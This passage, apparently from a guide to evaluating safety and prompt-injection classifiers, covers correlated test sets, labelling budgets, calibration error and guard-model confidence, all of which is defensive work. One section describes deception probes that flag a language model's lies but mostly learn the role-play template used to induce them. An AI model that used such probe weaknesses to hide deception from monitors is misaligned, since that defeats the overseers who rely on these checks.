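With 20 sets and a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, the effective number of sets is 20/6.7, or about three. This number can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many sets a developer adds.

| Test sets | Effective number, ρ = 0.05 | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
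| No limit | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

A developer can't detect this from the scores alone, because a deviation that all the sets share moves every score in the same direction and makes the scores look more consistent than they should. With $\tau$ at 10 points and a correlation of 0.3, the observed standard deviation would be about 8.4 points. A developer who divided that by $\sqrt{20}$ would report a standard error of 1.9 points, when the true figure is 5.8.

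More often, sets overlap within families, and the families are unrelated. If 20 sets form five families of four, and the correlation within a family is 0.6, they give about as much information as seven independent sets. A large family also has too much influence on a plain average, as *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) points out for benchmarks of robotics and spatial reasoning. Averaging within each family first, and then across families, prevents this.

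It isn't always obvious which sets form a family. Attack type would be a poor guide for Fomin's sets, for example, because scores vary more within types than between them. Overlap also matters more for some measurements than for others. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a method that generates extra training examples of a rare class. Eleven of the papers compared new methods with plain SMOTE on several splits of the same source, 282 comparisons in all. The source affected the size of a new method's advantage but not whether it outperformed plain SMOTE. The review recommends that papers report the number of source families beside the number of datasets.

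### Three subjects and one template

Test sets can differ visibly but still be alike in the ways that affect a classifier's score. For example, Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, collected honest and false answers from a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, covering 12 facts in each of three subjects (geography, science and history). A linear deception probe trained on one subject and tested on another had an AUC of 1.000 in all six combinations.

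The subjects are different, but every lie followed the same role-play instruction, which began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that a probe that had only learned to recognise the role-play would also score 1.000 on every subject. The three subjects therefore amount to one test set for checking whether the probe detects lies told in other ways.

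Nyoma then tried a second template, in which the model played a bluffing game and had to make the user believe something false. This experiment used a different kind of probe, which describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of neutral prompts, so that one probe can work on several language models. The probe's average AUC was 0.933 on a new family of models with the same template, 0.873 on the same family with a new template, and 0.821 when both changed.

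These scores are well above chance, so the template can't be the whole explanation. But the first probe's AUC didn't drop when the subject changed, while the second's dropped about 11 points when the template changed. A developer would therefore learn more from testing a third template than a fourth subject.

The sets also all had longer lie prompts than honest prompts. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen2.5 and one other model still worked, but the AUC for transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near zero. Padding seems to affect Phi-3 in unusual ways, so the cause of the drop is still unclear.

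### Checking for overlap before labelling

The easiest check is to record each set's authors, its templates, any model that generated its prompts, and who or what labelled it. This is also the only check that could have exposed the problem in *Rift* from the start, because comparing the three subjects cannot reveal a template they all share.

Statistical checks can compare inputs without any labels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several of them on handwritten digits and small photographs. One is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a measure of similarity between two examples. For sets $A$ and $B$,

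$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{\text{sim}}(A,A) + \overline{\text{sim}}(B,B) - 2\,\overline{\text{sim}}(A,B)$$

where each term is an average over pairs of examples. If the two sets have the same distribution, pairs drawn across them are about as similar as pairs drawn within them, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the developer shuffles the examples between the sets many times and recomputes it.

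Another check is to train a classifier to tell the sets apart, like the dataset-identity classifier described earlier, and test whether it beats guessing on held-out examples. A third is to compare the outputs of the classifier under test on each set. Rabanser and colleagues found that this third check detected shifts best overall. Another advantage is that it ignores differences that don't affect those outputs.

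All these tests become more sensitive with more data, so they can flag trivial differences. With 1,000 held-out examples, a classifier that tells two equally large sets apart 53.1% of the time is already significantly better than guessing. Even when two sets can be separated perfectly, the difference may not affect the score. Different signatures make emails from two companies easy to tell apart, but a filter that ignores signatures could score the same on both. Conversely, if two sets contain similar prompts but follow different labelling rules, comparing the inputs won't reveal the difference, although the filter's scores may differ widely.

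In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worked with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and examined the standard benchmarks for domain generalization. The domains within each benchmark clustered together and were "not well-separated", so they may amount to fewer independent settings than their number suggests.

They then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. A score for how unusual a dataset's images looked had a correlation of −0.10 with performance, which can't be distinguished from zero with only 33 datasets. A score for how far its class names were from ImageNet's correlated at −0.61, and the average of the two scores correlated at −0.76. A developer who had chosen test sets for their unusual images would have learned little about where CLIP fails.

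Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a difference is harmful using few labels. The tester labels only the examples that the set-distinguishing classifier most confidently assigns to the new set, then checks whether the classifier under test gets them right. Many errors would be a reason to label the whole set. The score on these examples isn't an estimate of accuracy on the whole set, because they are the least typical.

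### Comparing the scores of several classifiers

If several classifiers already have scores on the candidate sets, from published results or a small pilot, their correlations can reveal overlap. Two sets on which the same classifiers do well and badly are partly redundant. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, summarise such correlations in one number, the effective dimensionality:

$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

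The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the scores along their principal components, the independent directions in which the classifiers' results differ. ED is 1 if one direction accounts for all the differences, and $K$ if $K$ directions contribute equally.

The six benchmarks of a popular language model leaderboard had an ED of 1.7. The 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, had an ED of only 1.1. Topic labels were also a poor guide to variety in a test of programming ability, where 100 tasks spread over seven code libraries had an ED of about 19, compared with about 18 for 100 tasks that used a single library.

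ED differs from the effective number of test sets defined above. If all sets have equal variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, ED equals $K/(1+(K-1)\rho^2)$. Because $\rho$ is squared, 20 sets with a correlation of 0.3 have an ED of 7.4, more than twice their effective number of 3.0. Sha and Zhao treat ED as an upper bound.

Raw correlations also reflect general ability as well as overlap, since a strong classifier does well on every test set. To isolate the overlap, a developer should first subtract each classifier's average score from its score on each set. Fomin published accuracies for seven versions of the Llama-3.1-8B probe, which read different layers or tokens. After this subtraction, the scores on HarmBench and AdvBench, the two lists of harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.70. The scores on HarmBench and LLMail have a correlation of −0.96, so a change that helps on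 one tends to hurt on the other. Both correlations depend heavily on the two versions that read a different token.

HarmBench and AdvBench are therefore partly redundant for comparing these probes, but neither could replace the other in an estimate of average accuracy, because the main probe's accuracy on them differs by 48 points.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses correlations to choose among 54 benchmarks for AI agents. The procedure starts with the benchmark that has the lowest average correlation with the others. At each later step, it adds the benchmark whose highest correlation with those already chosen is lowest. After 12 choices, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12.

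Such results depend on which models the scores come from. Sha and Zhao found that scores on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks correlated at −0.64 across 188 well-known models but at about +0.5 across all 4,576. For a prompt filter, the scores should come from other, similar filters.

### Dividing labels among test sets

Once a developer has removed or merged overlapping sets, the remaining question is how to divide the labels. With $K$ independent sets of $m$ examples each, the earlier formula for the variance of the average becomes

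$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Km}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is roughly $p(1-p)$. Suppose accuracy is about 85%, $\tau$ is 10 points and the developer can afford 2,000 labels.

| Test sets | Examples in each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 7.1 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 20 | 1.3 points |

Every row has the same total number of labels, so sampling noise contributes 0.8 points in each, and the rest comes from having few sets. If new sets cost nothing, the best plan would be to label one example from each of 2,000 sets.

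New sets do cost something, because somebody has to find a source, get permission to use it and write labelling instructions. Let a new set cost as much as $c$ labels. A budget of $B$ labels then pays for $K = B/(c+m)$ sets, and the variance becomes

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{B}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right)(c+m)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the best number of examples per set:

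$$m^* = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{c}$$

The optimal set size $m^*$ does not depend on the budget $B$, so a developer with more money should buy more sets of the same size. If a new set costs as much as 200 labels, $m^*$ is about 50. The table shows what a budget worth 10,000 labels would buy.

| Examples per set | Sets | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 470 | 2.20 points |
| 25 | 44 | 1,100 | 1.85 points |
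| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 1.77 points |
| 100 | 33 | 3,300 | 1.85 points |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 2.06 points |
| 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 3.19 points |

Any number of examples from 25 to 100 is nearly as good as 50, so a rough guess at $\tau$ and $c$ is enough. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) addresses the same trade-off in clustered data and suggests estimating the variances from a pilot, then comparing possible designs and their costs.

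When sets hardly vary, the best plan can be a few sets with more items in each. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* compares designs for deciding from a small sample whether quality is acceptable. In one scenario, each new cluster costs $500 and each sample $10. With a correlation of only 0.01 within clusters, the cheapest design listed has two clusters of 13 samples and costs $1,260, compared with $5,200 for ten clusters of two. The correlation is higher, about 0.08, in the example with 85% accuracy and a $\tau$ of 10 points. A plan with two sets is also risky if nobody knows the correlation in advance, because two sets are too few to estimate it.

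Overlap changes the calculation more than any error in $m^*$. If the 40 sets in the table had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be 5.7 points instead of 1.8. If unrelated sets were five times as expensive to find, with each costing as much as 1,000 labels, the same budget would buy nine of them with 111 examples each. The standard error would then be 3.5 points, so the developer would still do better to buy the unrelated sets.

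### When each set's own score matters

Fifty examples per set are enough to estimate the average score because the sampling errors in different sets largely cancel. But with 50 examples, a single set's score at 85% accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide for an operator to judge whether the filter works well on, say, legal emails.

A margin of 5 points takes about 245 labels per set when the score is about 80%, so 40 sets need 9,800 labels, compared with 2,000 in the best plan for the average. The margin holds for each set separately. To be 95% sure that the margins for 20 sets all hold at once, a developer would need about 585 labels per set by the simplest correction, which divides the 5% risk equally among the sets.

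Small sets also make the lowest score understate the filter's accuracy. If a filter were exactly 85% accurate on each of 20 sets, the lowest score from 50 examples per set would typically be about 75%. A developer who sees a low score on a small set should label more examples from it before concluding that the filter has a problem there.

### Estimating the number of sets from a pilot

For the average score of one classifier, a pilot gives a direct estimate of how many sets are needed. If each set is large, the number of independent sets for a margin of error $h$ is about

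$$K = \left(\frac{1.96\,\hat\tau}{h}\right)^2$$

With the $\hat\tau$ of 16.4 points from Fomin's 17 datasets, a margin of 5 points requires about 42 datasets. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of $\hat\tau$. With a pilot of ten sets and normally distributed true scores, the number needed could be anywhere from half to more than three times the estimate. Medical trials that randomise whole clinics or schools have the same difficulty. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that nobody knows how early in a trial an estimate of the correlation within clusters becomes stable enough to use.

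Many studies compare several methods and report a ranking, which has no single $\tau$. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, offer a method for this case. They ask how many datasets a study needs so that two independent studies of that size would probably reach similar results. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run all the methods on a first batch of $N$ datasets, and record the ranking on each.
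2. Draw two imitation studies of $n$ datasets each from the batch, with replacement, and compute the MMD between their rankings. Two rankings count as similar if they put most pairs of methods in the same order.
3. Repeat this many times for each $n$ up to $N/2$, and find the value $q(n)$ that 95% of the results stay below.
4. Fit the line $\log q(n) = \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}\log n$, which Matteucci and Neumann prove holds approximately for large $n$.
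5. Calculate the size at which $q(n)$ reaches the chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, which is $n^* = e^{2\beta}/\varepsilon^2$.
6. If $n^*$ is larger than $N$, add another batch and start again from step 2.

As with an ordinary average, halving the tolerance takes four times as many datasets.

Matteucci and Neumann simulated this procedure on an existing comparison of 32 ways to turn categories, such as country names, into numbers that a classifier can use. They set the tolerance to the MMD between two rankings that disagree on 5% of pairs, and added datasets in batches of ten. The procedure stopped at 20 datasets, with an estimate that 13 were needed. When they continued to 30 and 40 datasets, the estimate was 12. Checking whether the same methods are consistently the best took about 15 datasets in a typical configuration, under a looser tolerance.

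These numbers are much lower than the 42 datasets for Fomin's probe, but they are answers to a different question. They apply only to the pool that supplied the datasets, and Matteucci and Neumann say that extending them to new datasets requires a representative pool. If the pool is full of near-copies, the imitation studies will agree closely and the estimate of $n^*$ will be too low, so a developer should merge related sets before running the procedure.

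## Whether the classifier's confidence scores hold up

Many systems act on a classifier's probabilities as well as its answers. In the pipeline of Majhi and colleagues, for example, confident answers skipped the second check. Checking whether these probabilities can be trusted takes more test data than measuring accuracy, and the result can vary between settings just as much as accuracy does.

### Expected calibration error

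The usual way to measure calibration is to group the test examples into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. With $N$ examples in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $\text{acc}$ is the accuracy in a bin and $\text{conf}$ the average confidence. A reliability table sets out the parts of this sum. Here is one for an invented filter tested on 1,000 prompts:

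| Confidence | Prompts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 50 | 55% | 52% | 3 points |
| 60–70% | 50 | 65% | 58% | 7 points |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 66% | 9 points |
| 80–90% | 200 | 86% | 75% | 11 points |
| 90–100% | 600 | 97% | 91% | 6 points |

Weighting each bin's gap by the bin's share of the prompts gives an ECE of 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points. This filter is overconfident in every bin, so its ECE equals the difference between its average confidence (88.9%) and its accuracy (81.7%). If it were overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the ECE would be larger than that difference.

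Another version bins examples by the predicted probability of one class, such as "malicious", and compares that probability with the share of examples in the bin that belong to the class. This suits a filter better. Suppose half of a filter's 90%-confident answers are "malicious" and half are "benign", and that 82% of the "malicious" answers and 98% of the "benign" ones are correct. Together they average 90%, so the two errors cancel when examples are binned by confidence. Binning by the probability of "malicious" puts the two groups in separate bins, where both errors are visible.

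### The Brier score

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and useless. If 10% of prompts are malicious, a filter that gives every prompt a probability of 0.1 has an ECE of zero. The Brier score avoids this problem, and it needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the label $y_i$, which is 1 for a malicious prompt and 0 for a benign one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

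(Some papers add up the squared differences over all classes, which doubles the score when there are two.) As Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, note, the score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term for sharpness. Write $c(p)$ for the true share of malicious prompts among those that get probability $p$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c(p))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[c(p)(1-c(p))\big]}_{\text{sharpness}}$$

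The second term is small when the classifier separates prompts into groups that are nearly all malicious or nearly all benign. The filter that always outputs 0.1 has a calibration term of zero and a Brier score of 0.09. Another filter gives a probability of 0.8 to 10 prompts in every 100, 9 of them malicious, and 0.05 to the other 90, 1 of them malicious. Its ECE is worse, at 0.045, but its Brier score is better, at 0.021.

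Brier scores from different settings are hard to compare because they depend on the share of malicious prompts. A filter that used the true share as every prompt's probability of being malicious would score 0.25 where half of the prompts are malicious and 0.01 where 1% are. Reporting that baseline beside each score therefore helps.

### Apparent miscalibration from small samples

A perfectly calibrated classifier will still have an ECE above zero on any finite test set, because binomial noise moves the accuracy in each bin away from the true value. The ECE adds up the sizes of these gaps and ignores their direction, so the noise never cancels out. In a bin with $m$ examples and a true share $q$, the average gap from noise alone is about

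$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}}$$

since a normally distributed error is on average about 0.8 standard errors in size. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer tests it on 200 examples in ten equal bins. Each bin has 20 examples, and $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ averages 0.39 over the bins, so the ECE will be about $0.8 \times 0.39/\sqrt{20} = 0.07$. With 20,000 examples it will be about 0.007. A classifier that is usually confident has less noise. If all its probabilities were between 0.9 and 1, the ECE from 200 examples would be about 0.037.

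A developer can easily estimate the noise for a particular test set by simulation. Each example is randomly marked right or wrong, with the classifier's confidence as the probability of being right, and the ECE is computed from these simulated results. Repeating this many times shows what ECE a perfectly calibrated classifier would get. For the reliability table above, it would get about 0.016, so most of the measured 0.072 is real miscalibration.

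Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated how much data it takes to detect miscalibration. They used a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably. By comparison, 500 examples are enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within 2.6 points.

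Spreading labels over many small test sets works well for measuring average accuracy but badly for expected calibration error (ECE). With 50 examples per set, split into ten bins, noise alone gives an ECE of about 0.14. Averaging over 40 such sets does not help, because the noise pushes every set's ECE upwards.

### How many bins to use

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. Suppose a filter gives 100 answers with 82% confidence, of which 92 are right, and 100 with 88% confidence, of which 78 are right. Each group is off by 10 points. But if both groups fall in one bin, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 85%, so the gap is zero. Kumar and colleagues found this effect in an image classifier tested on 25,000 ImageNet photographs. With 15 bins, the measured calibration error was about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

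Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, worked out how to balance the two problems. For $B$ bins of equal width and $n$ test examples, the expected error in the ECE is at most

$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the true share can change as the predicted probability changes. The first term is the error that bins hide, and the second is noise. The sum is smallest when $B$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$, and the total error then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$. Halving it takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times for accuracy. The bound is too loose to predict the actual error. With 1,000 examples and $L = 1$, it recommends about 23 bins but allows an error of up to 0.27.

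The standard way to measure calibration error is to sort examples by confidence into 15 bins of equal width and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin. Confident classifiers put most examples in the top bin, so the lower bins have only a few examples each and their gaps between confidence and accuracy are very noisy. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of examples gave consistently less biased estimates.

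A debiased estimator goes further and subtracts the expected noise, much as the earlier estimate of $\tau$ did. It works with squared gaps, and for a bin with $m$ examples it uses

$$\big(\text{acc} - \text{conf}\big)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}{m-1}$$

If a bin has 20 examples, an average confidence of 85% and 15 right answers, the squared gap is 0.0100. Subtracting the correction of 0.0099 leaves 0.0001, so the 10-point gap is no evidence of miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples the corrected estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas for the ordinary estimator it grows in proportion to the number of bins. The corrected estimate can be negative, which makes it suitable for averaging over many small test sets, as long as negative values are not rounded up to zero first.

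Roelofs and colleagues propose another method, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Its bias was about 30% smaller than the debiased estimator's in simulations based on real image classifiers, but the debiased estimator did better when the classifier was perfectly calibrated. When they used ECE to pick the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers, they chose correctly for three classifiers with the usual 15 bins and for seven with their own method.

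Any of these estimates of calibration error should be reported with a confidence interval. Many papers use the bootstrap, but Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) show in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* that bootstrap intervals contain the true value too rarely, especially when the error is small. They derive an interval that avoids this problem, and suggest that a company could call its model indistinguishable from a calibrated one if the interval includes zero. A smaller test set makes that standard easier to meet because it widens the interval, so the upper end of the interval is more informative than whether it includes zero.

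### Temperature scaling

Developers can often fix miscalibration without retraining. Before a classifier outputs a probability, it computes a logit $z$, such as the weighted sum in a linear probe. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

The developer chooses the $T$ that makes the correct labels of a calibration set most probable. A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. With $T = 2$, 0.97 becomes 0.85 and 0.80 becomes 0.67. The order of the examples stays the same, so AUC does not change. The answers at a threshold of 0.5 also stay the same.

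The right temperature depends on how accurate the classifier is at each level of confidence, which varies between settings. Suppose a filter gives many prompts a 0.97 probability of being malicious, but only 85% of them are. A temperature of 2 corrects this. At another site, where 60% of the prompts with that score are malicious, the right temperature would be about 8.6. A developer who reused a temperature of 2 there would report a probability of 85% for prompts that are malicious 60% of the time.

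Temperature scaling cannot correct for a change in the share of malicious prompts, because it always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. If each class looks the same in both settings but the malicious share falls from 50% to 1%, every logit should fall by 4.6, the difference between the logits of 50% and 1%. A probability of 0.97 should then become 0.25, and 0.5 should become 0.01. Platt scaling can make this correction because it fits an offset as well as a scale, but it needs labelled examples from the new setting.

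### Image classifiers under real shifts

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues evaluated uncertainty estimates under dataset shift in *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* (2019). Later studies of calibration under shift mostly used synthetic changes such as blur and noise. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tested real shifts in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). They trained 420 models on eight imaging tasks, from recognising animals in photographs to grading eye disease, and tested them on images from new scanners, hospitals or places. They compared five ways of training and ten ways of correcting the probabilities afterwards.

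For single models, adding unrelated images to the calibration set improved calibration most reliably. The researchers added photographs of textures, about one for every ten calibration images, and labelled each one as equally likely to belong to every class. They then fitted the temperature as usual. Corrections that used the textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even for mammograms and tissue slides, which look nothing like textures. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifts.

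This probably works because textures belong to none of the classes, so fitting to them favours a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. That helps when a model is overconfident on shifted images, but it can make the model underconfident on images like those in its training data. On five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on the original distribution, sometimes substantially worse.

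Changes to training also helped, provided that nobody corrected the probabilities afterwards. Label smoothing makes each training label slightly less certain. With two classes and the study's setting of 0.05, a label of 1 becomes 0.975. Entropy regularisation penalises the model for concentrating its probability on one class. Models trained with both techniques had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of those seven their ECE was half that of models trained the ordinary way. Neither technique was as consistent on its own.

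Starting from a large pretrained model improved calibration on both the original and the shifted images, whichever correction was used. Averaging the predictions of three models did too. The averaged predictions were best calibrated under shift when the researchers fitted a temperature to each model before averaging, and adding textures often made their calibration worse. The study did not test whether adding unrelated text would have the same effect on a prompt filter.

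### A Polish safety classifier

Most of the image classifiers were overconfident, but a shift in the inputs can also make a classifier underconfident. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, fine-tuned a Polish language encoder with 124 million parameters to detect five kinds of harmful text. They tested it on 520 harmful jailbreak-style prompts, which are mostly commands ("Devise a strategy…"), while the training text is mostly statements. The table gives the results for an early version. The average probability is the one the classifier gave to text that belongs to the category.

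| Category | Average probability, validation data | Average probability, new prompts | AUC, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Sexual content | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.94 |

For sexual content and self-harm, the classifier still ranked the new prompts well, but its probabilities had fallen by about two thirds or more, and it missed most of the harmful prompts at a threshold of 0.5. Górski and colleagues therefore concluded that the classifier had lost calibration but could still tell harmful text from harmless. This diagnosis is less certain for crime, where the AUC of 0.72 is weak and has a margin of error of about 0.1, because only 15 of the 520 prompts were not about crime.

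Corrections fitted on the validation data helped only slightly on the new prompts. The macro F1 (the average F1 over the five categories) was 0.178 at a threshold of 0.5. Platt scaling raised it to 0.218. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the probabilities, raised it to 0.216. Thresholds chosen on the new prompts gave 0.603, but that figure is optimistic because the thresholds were tested on the same prompts.

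For their final classifier, the researchers used 172 of the new prompts for fitting and 348 for testing. Choosing thresholds raised the macro F1 from 0.493 to 0.603, and fitting temperatures as well raised it to 0.699. They conclude that temperature scaling transfers. However, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of prompts, so a different threshold alone could achieve the same result. The extra gain probably arose because the threshold search left out very low values. A threshold low enough to flag every prompt as crime would score an F1 of 0.985 for that category, but the threshold chosen as best for one version of the classifier scored only 0.675.

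The fitted thresholds also failed on harmless text. Because 97% of the new prompts were about crime, the fitting process barely penalized false positives. The resulting temperature of 4.3 and threshold of 0.025 for crime made the classifier flag every safe text as crime. Górski and colleagues then refitted the same classifier on data that included 1,741 safe texts. This gave a temperature of 0.65 for crime, which sharpens the probabilities instead of flattening them. The classifier now flagged only 5.5% of safe texts, but its macro F1 on the jailbreak-style prompts fell from 0.700 to 0.496.

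The temperatures fitted on the new prompts had a mixed effect on calibration, improving the Brier score from 0.075 to 0.068 but raising the ECE from 0.092 to 0.107. With 520 examples, a difference of 0.015 in ECE could easily be noise. More training data in the right style seems a better remedy. After the researchers added 340 synthetic crime prompts written as orders, the average probability for crime on the new prompts rose from 0.19 to around 0.55.

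### Guard models and confident mistakes

Larger guard models are also unevenly calibrated. Lek and colleagues measured the calibration of 13 guards, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on seven datasets meant to be new to all of them. LLaDA-Guard is their own model.

| Guard model | Average ECE | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.019 | 0.160 | 0.33 |
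| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.266 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.238 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.035 | 0.305 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.271 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.032 | 0.269 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.033 | 0.654 | 0.63 |

Every guard in the table has its lowest ECE on XSTest-Response, where even Granite Guardian looks well calibrated. Granite Guardian's highest ECE is on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito. A developer who tested only on XSTest-Response would have found almost no difference in calibration between these guards.

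Seven datasets are enough for some of the comparisons. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE is 0.051 lower than Qwen3Guard's, with a margin of error of about 0.043 if we treat the datasets as the sample. It is only 0.008 lower than Llama Guard 3's, with a margin of about 0.07, so either of those two could be better calibrated on similar datasets.

An average gap can hide the most harmful errors, which are wrong answers given with high confidence. Lek and colleagues also measured the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. In the invented reliability table, 54 of the 600 most confident answers are wrong, so this share is 5.4%. A calibrated filter with the same confidence scores would have a share of 1.8%. A guard that never exceeded 90% confidence would score zero regardless of its accuracy, so a low score needs careful interpretation. Qwen3Guard was the best of the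 13 guards at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but it made substantially more high-confidence errors than LLaDA-Guard.

The last column of the table, negative log-likelihood, is also sensitive to confident mistakes. The loss on each example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the guard gave to the correct label. This loss is 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same average ECE, but Llama Guard 4's negative log-likelihood is more than three times as high, which suggests that some of its errors are extremely confident.

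NotInject is a set of harmless prompts that contain trigger words. On prompts with three trigger words, Granite Guardian raised 12 false alarms, with an average confidence of 71%. WildGuard wrongly flagged only one prompt with two trigger words, but did so with 99.4% confidence. A rule that sent answers below 90% confidence to a person would catch many of Granite Guardian's mistakes but miss that one. The counts are too small to rank the guards, but they show that a guard that makes fewer errors can make ones that are harder to catch.

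### One threshold in several settings

A change in calibration also changes the effect of a fixed threshold. In this invented example, a filter's logits are normally distributed in each class, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and class averages four units apart. The three sites differ only in that all the logits at the second and third are 1.5 units higher or lower than at the first.

| Site | Average logit, benign | Average logit, malicious | AUC | False-positive rate at 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 |
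|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | −3.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 2.3% | 75% |
| Emails | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.97 | 15.9% | 95% |
| Forum | −4.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.1% | 37% |

The filter ranks prompts equally well at all three sites, so the AUC doesn't reveal a problem. But the email operator gets seven times as many false alarms as the help desk, and the filter misses most attacks on the forum. Keeping the false-positive rate at 2.3% would require thresholds of 0.82 for emails and 0.18 for the forum.

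The Polish classifier's false-positive rate varied even more. With the thresholds that flagged 5.5% of safe texts, it flagged 10% of the negatives in a cyberbullying dataset, 33% in a set of near-misses for hate speech, 36% in translated prompts and 86% in posts that moderators had left online. Górski and colleagues point out that much of the variation comes from what each dataset counts as negative. Many of the posts left online are full of swearing, which the classifier is meant to detect, so recalibration would not fix the 86% rate. A new threshold is the right fix only if the filter still ranks that site's prompts well.

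Setting the threshold locally takes a fair number of benign prompts. If an operator picks the threshold that flags 10 of 1,000 benign prompts, the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

### A good average over twelve studies

Calibration errors in opposite directions cancel when a tester pools results from several settings, just as they do within a bin. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Researchers checked the model in 12 studies with 10,014 patients, 1,897 of whom had a clot. For each study, they divided the number of cases the model predicted by the number observed, so a ratio of 1 means the predicted risks were right on average.

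The average ratio over the 12 studies was 1.02, close to the ideal value of 1, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.32. The prediction interval for a new population was much wider, from 0.38 to 2.72. If 19% of patients in a new hospital had a clot, as in the 12 studies together, the model's average predicted risk there could be anywhere from 7% to 52%. The prediction interval implies a $\tau$ of about 0.42 on the logarithmic scale, so the expected number of cases was typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

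The same thing can happen between groups within one dataset. Among 1.1 million British women, the Framingham score for heart disease and QRISK2, a newer score, had similar overall ratios of 1.03 and 1.01. But Framingham overestimated the risk for women aged 40 to 64 and underestimated it for those aged 70 to 74, while QRISK2 was accurate in every age group.

Riley and colleagues recommend reporting calibration separately for each hospital or study, with a prediction interval. In a review of 78 external validation studies published in 2010, 68% reported no evaluation of calibration.

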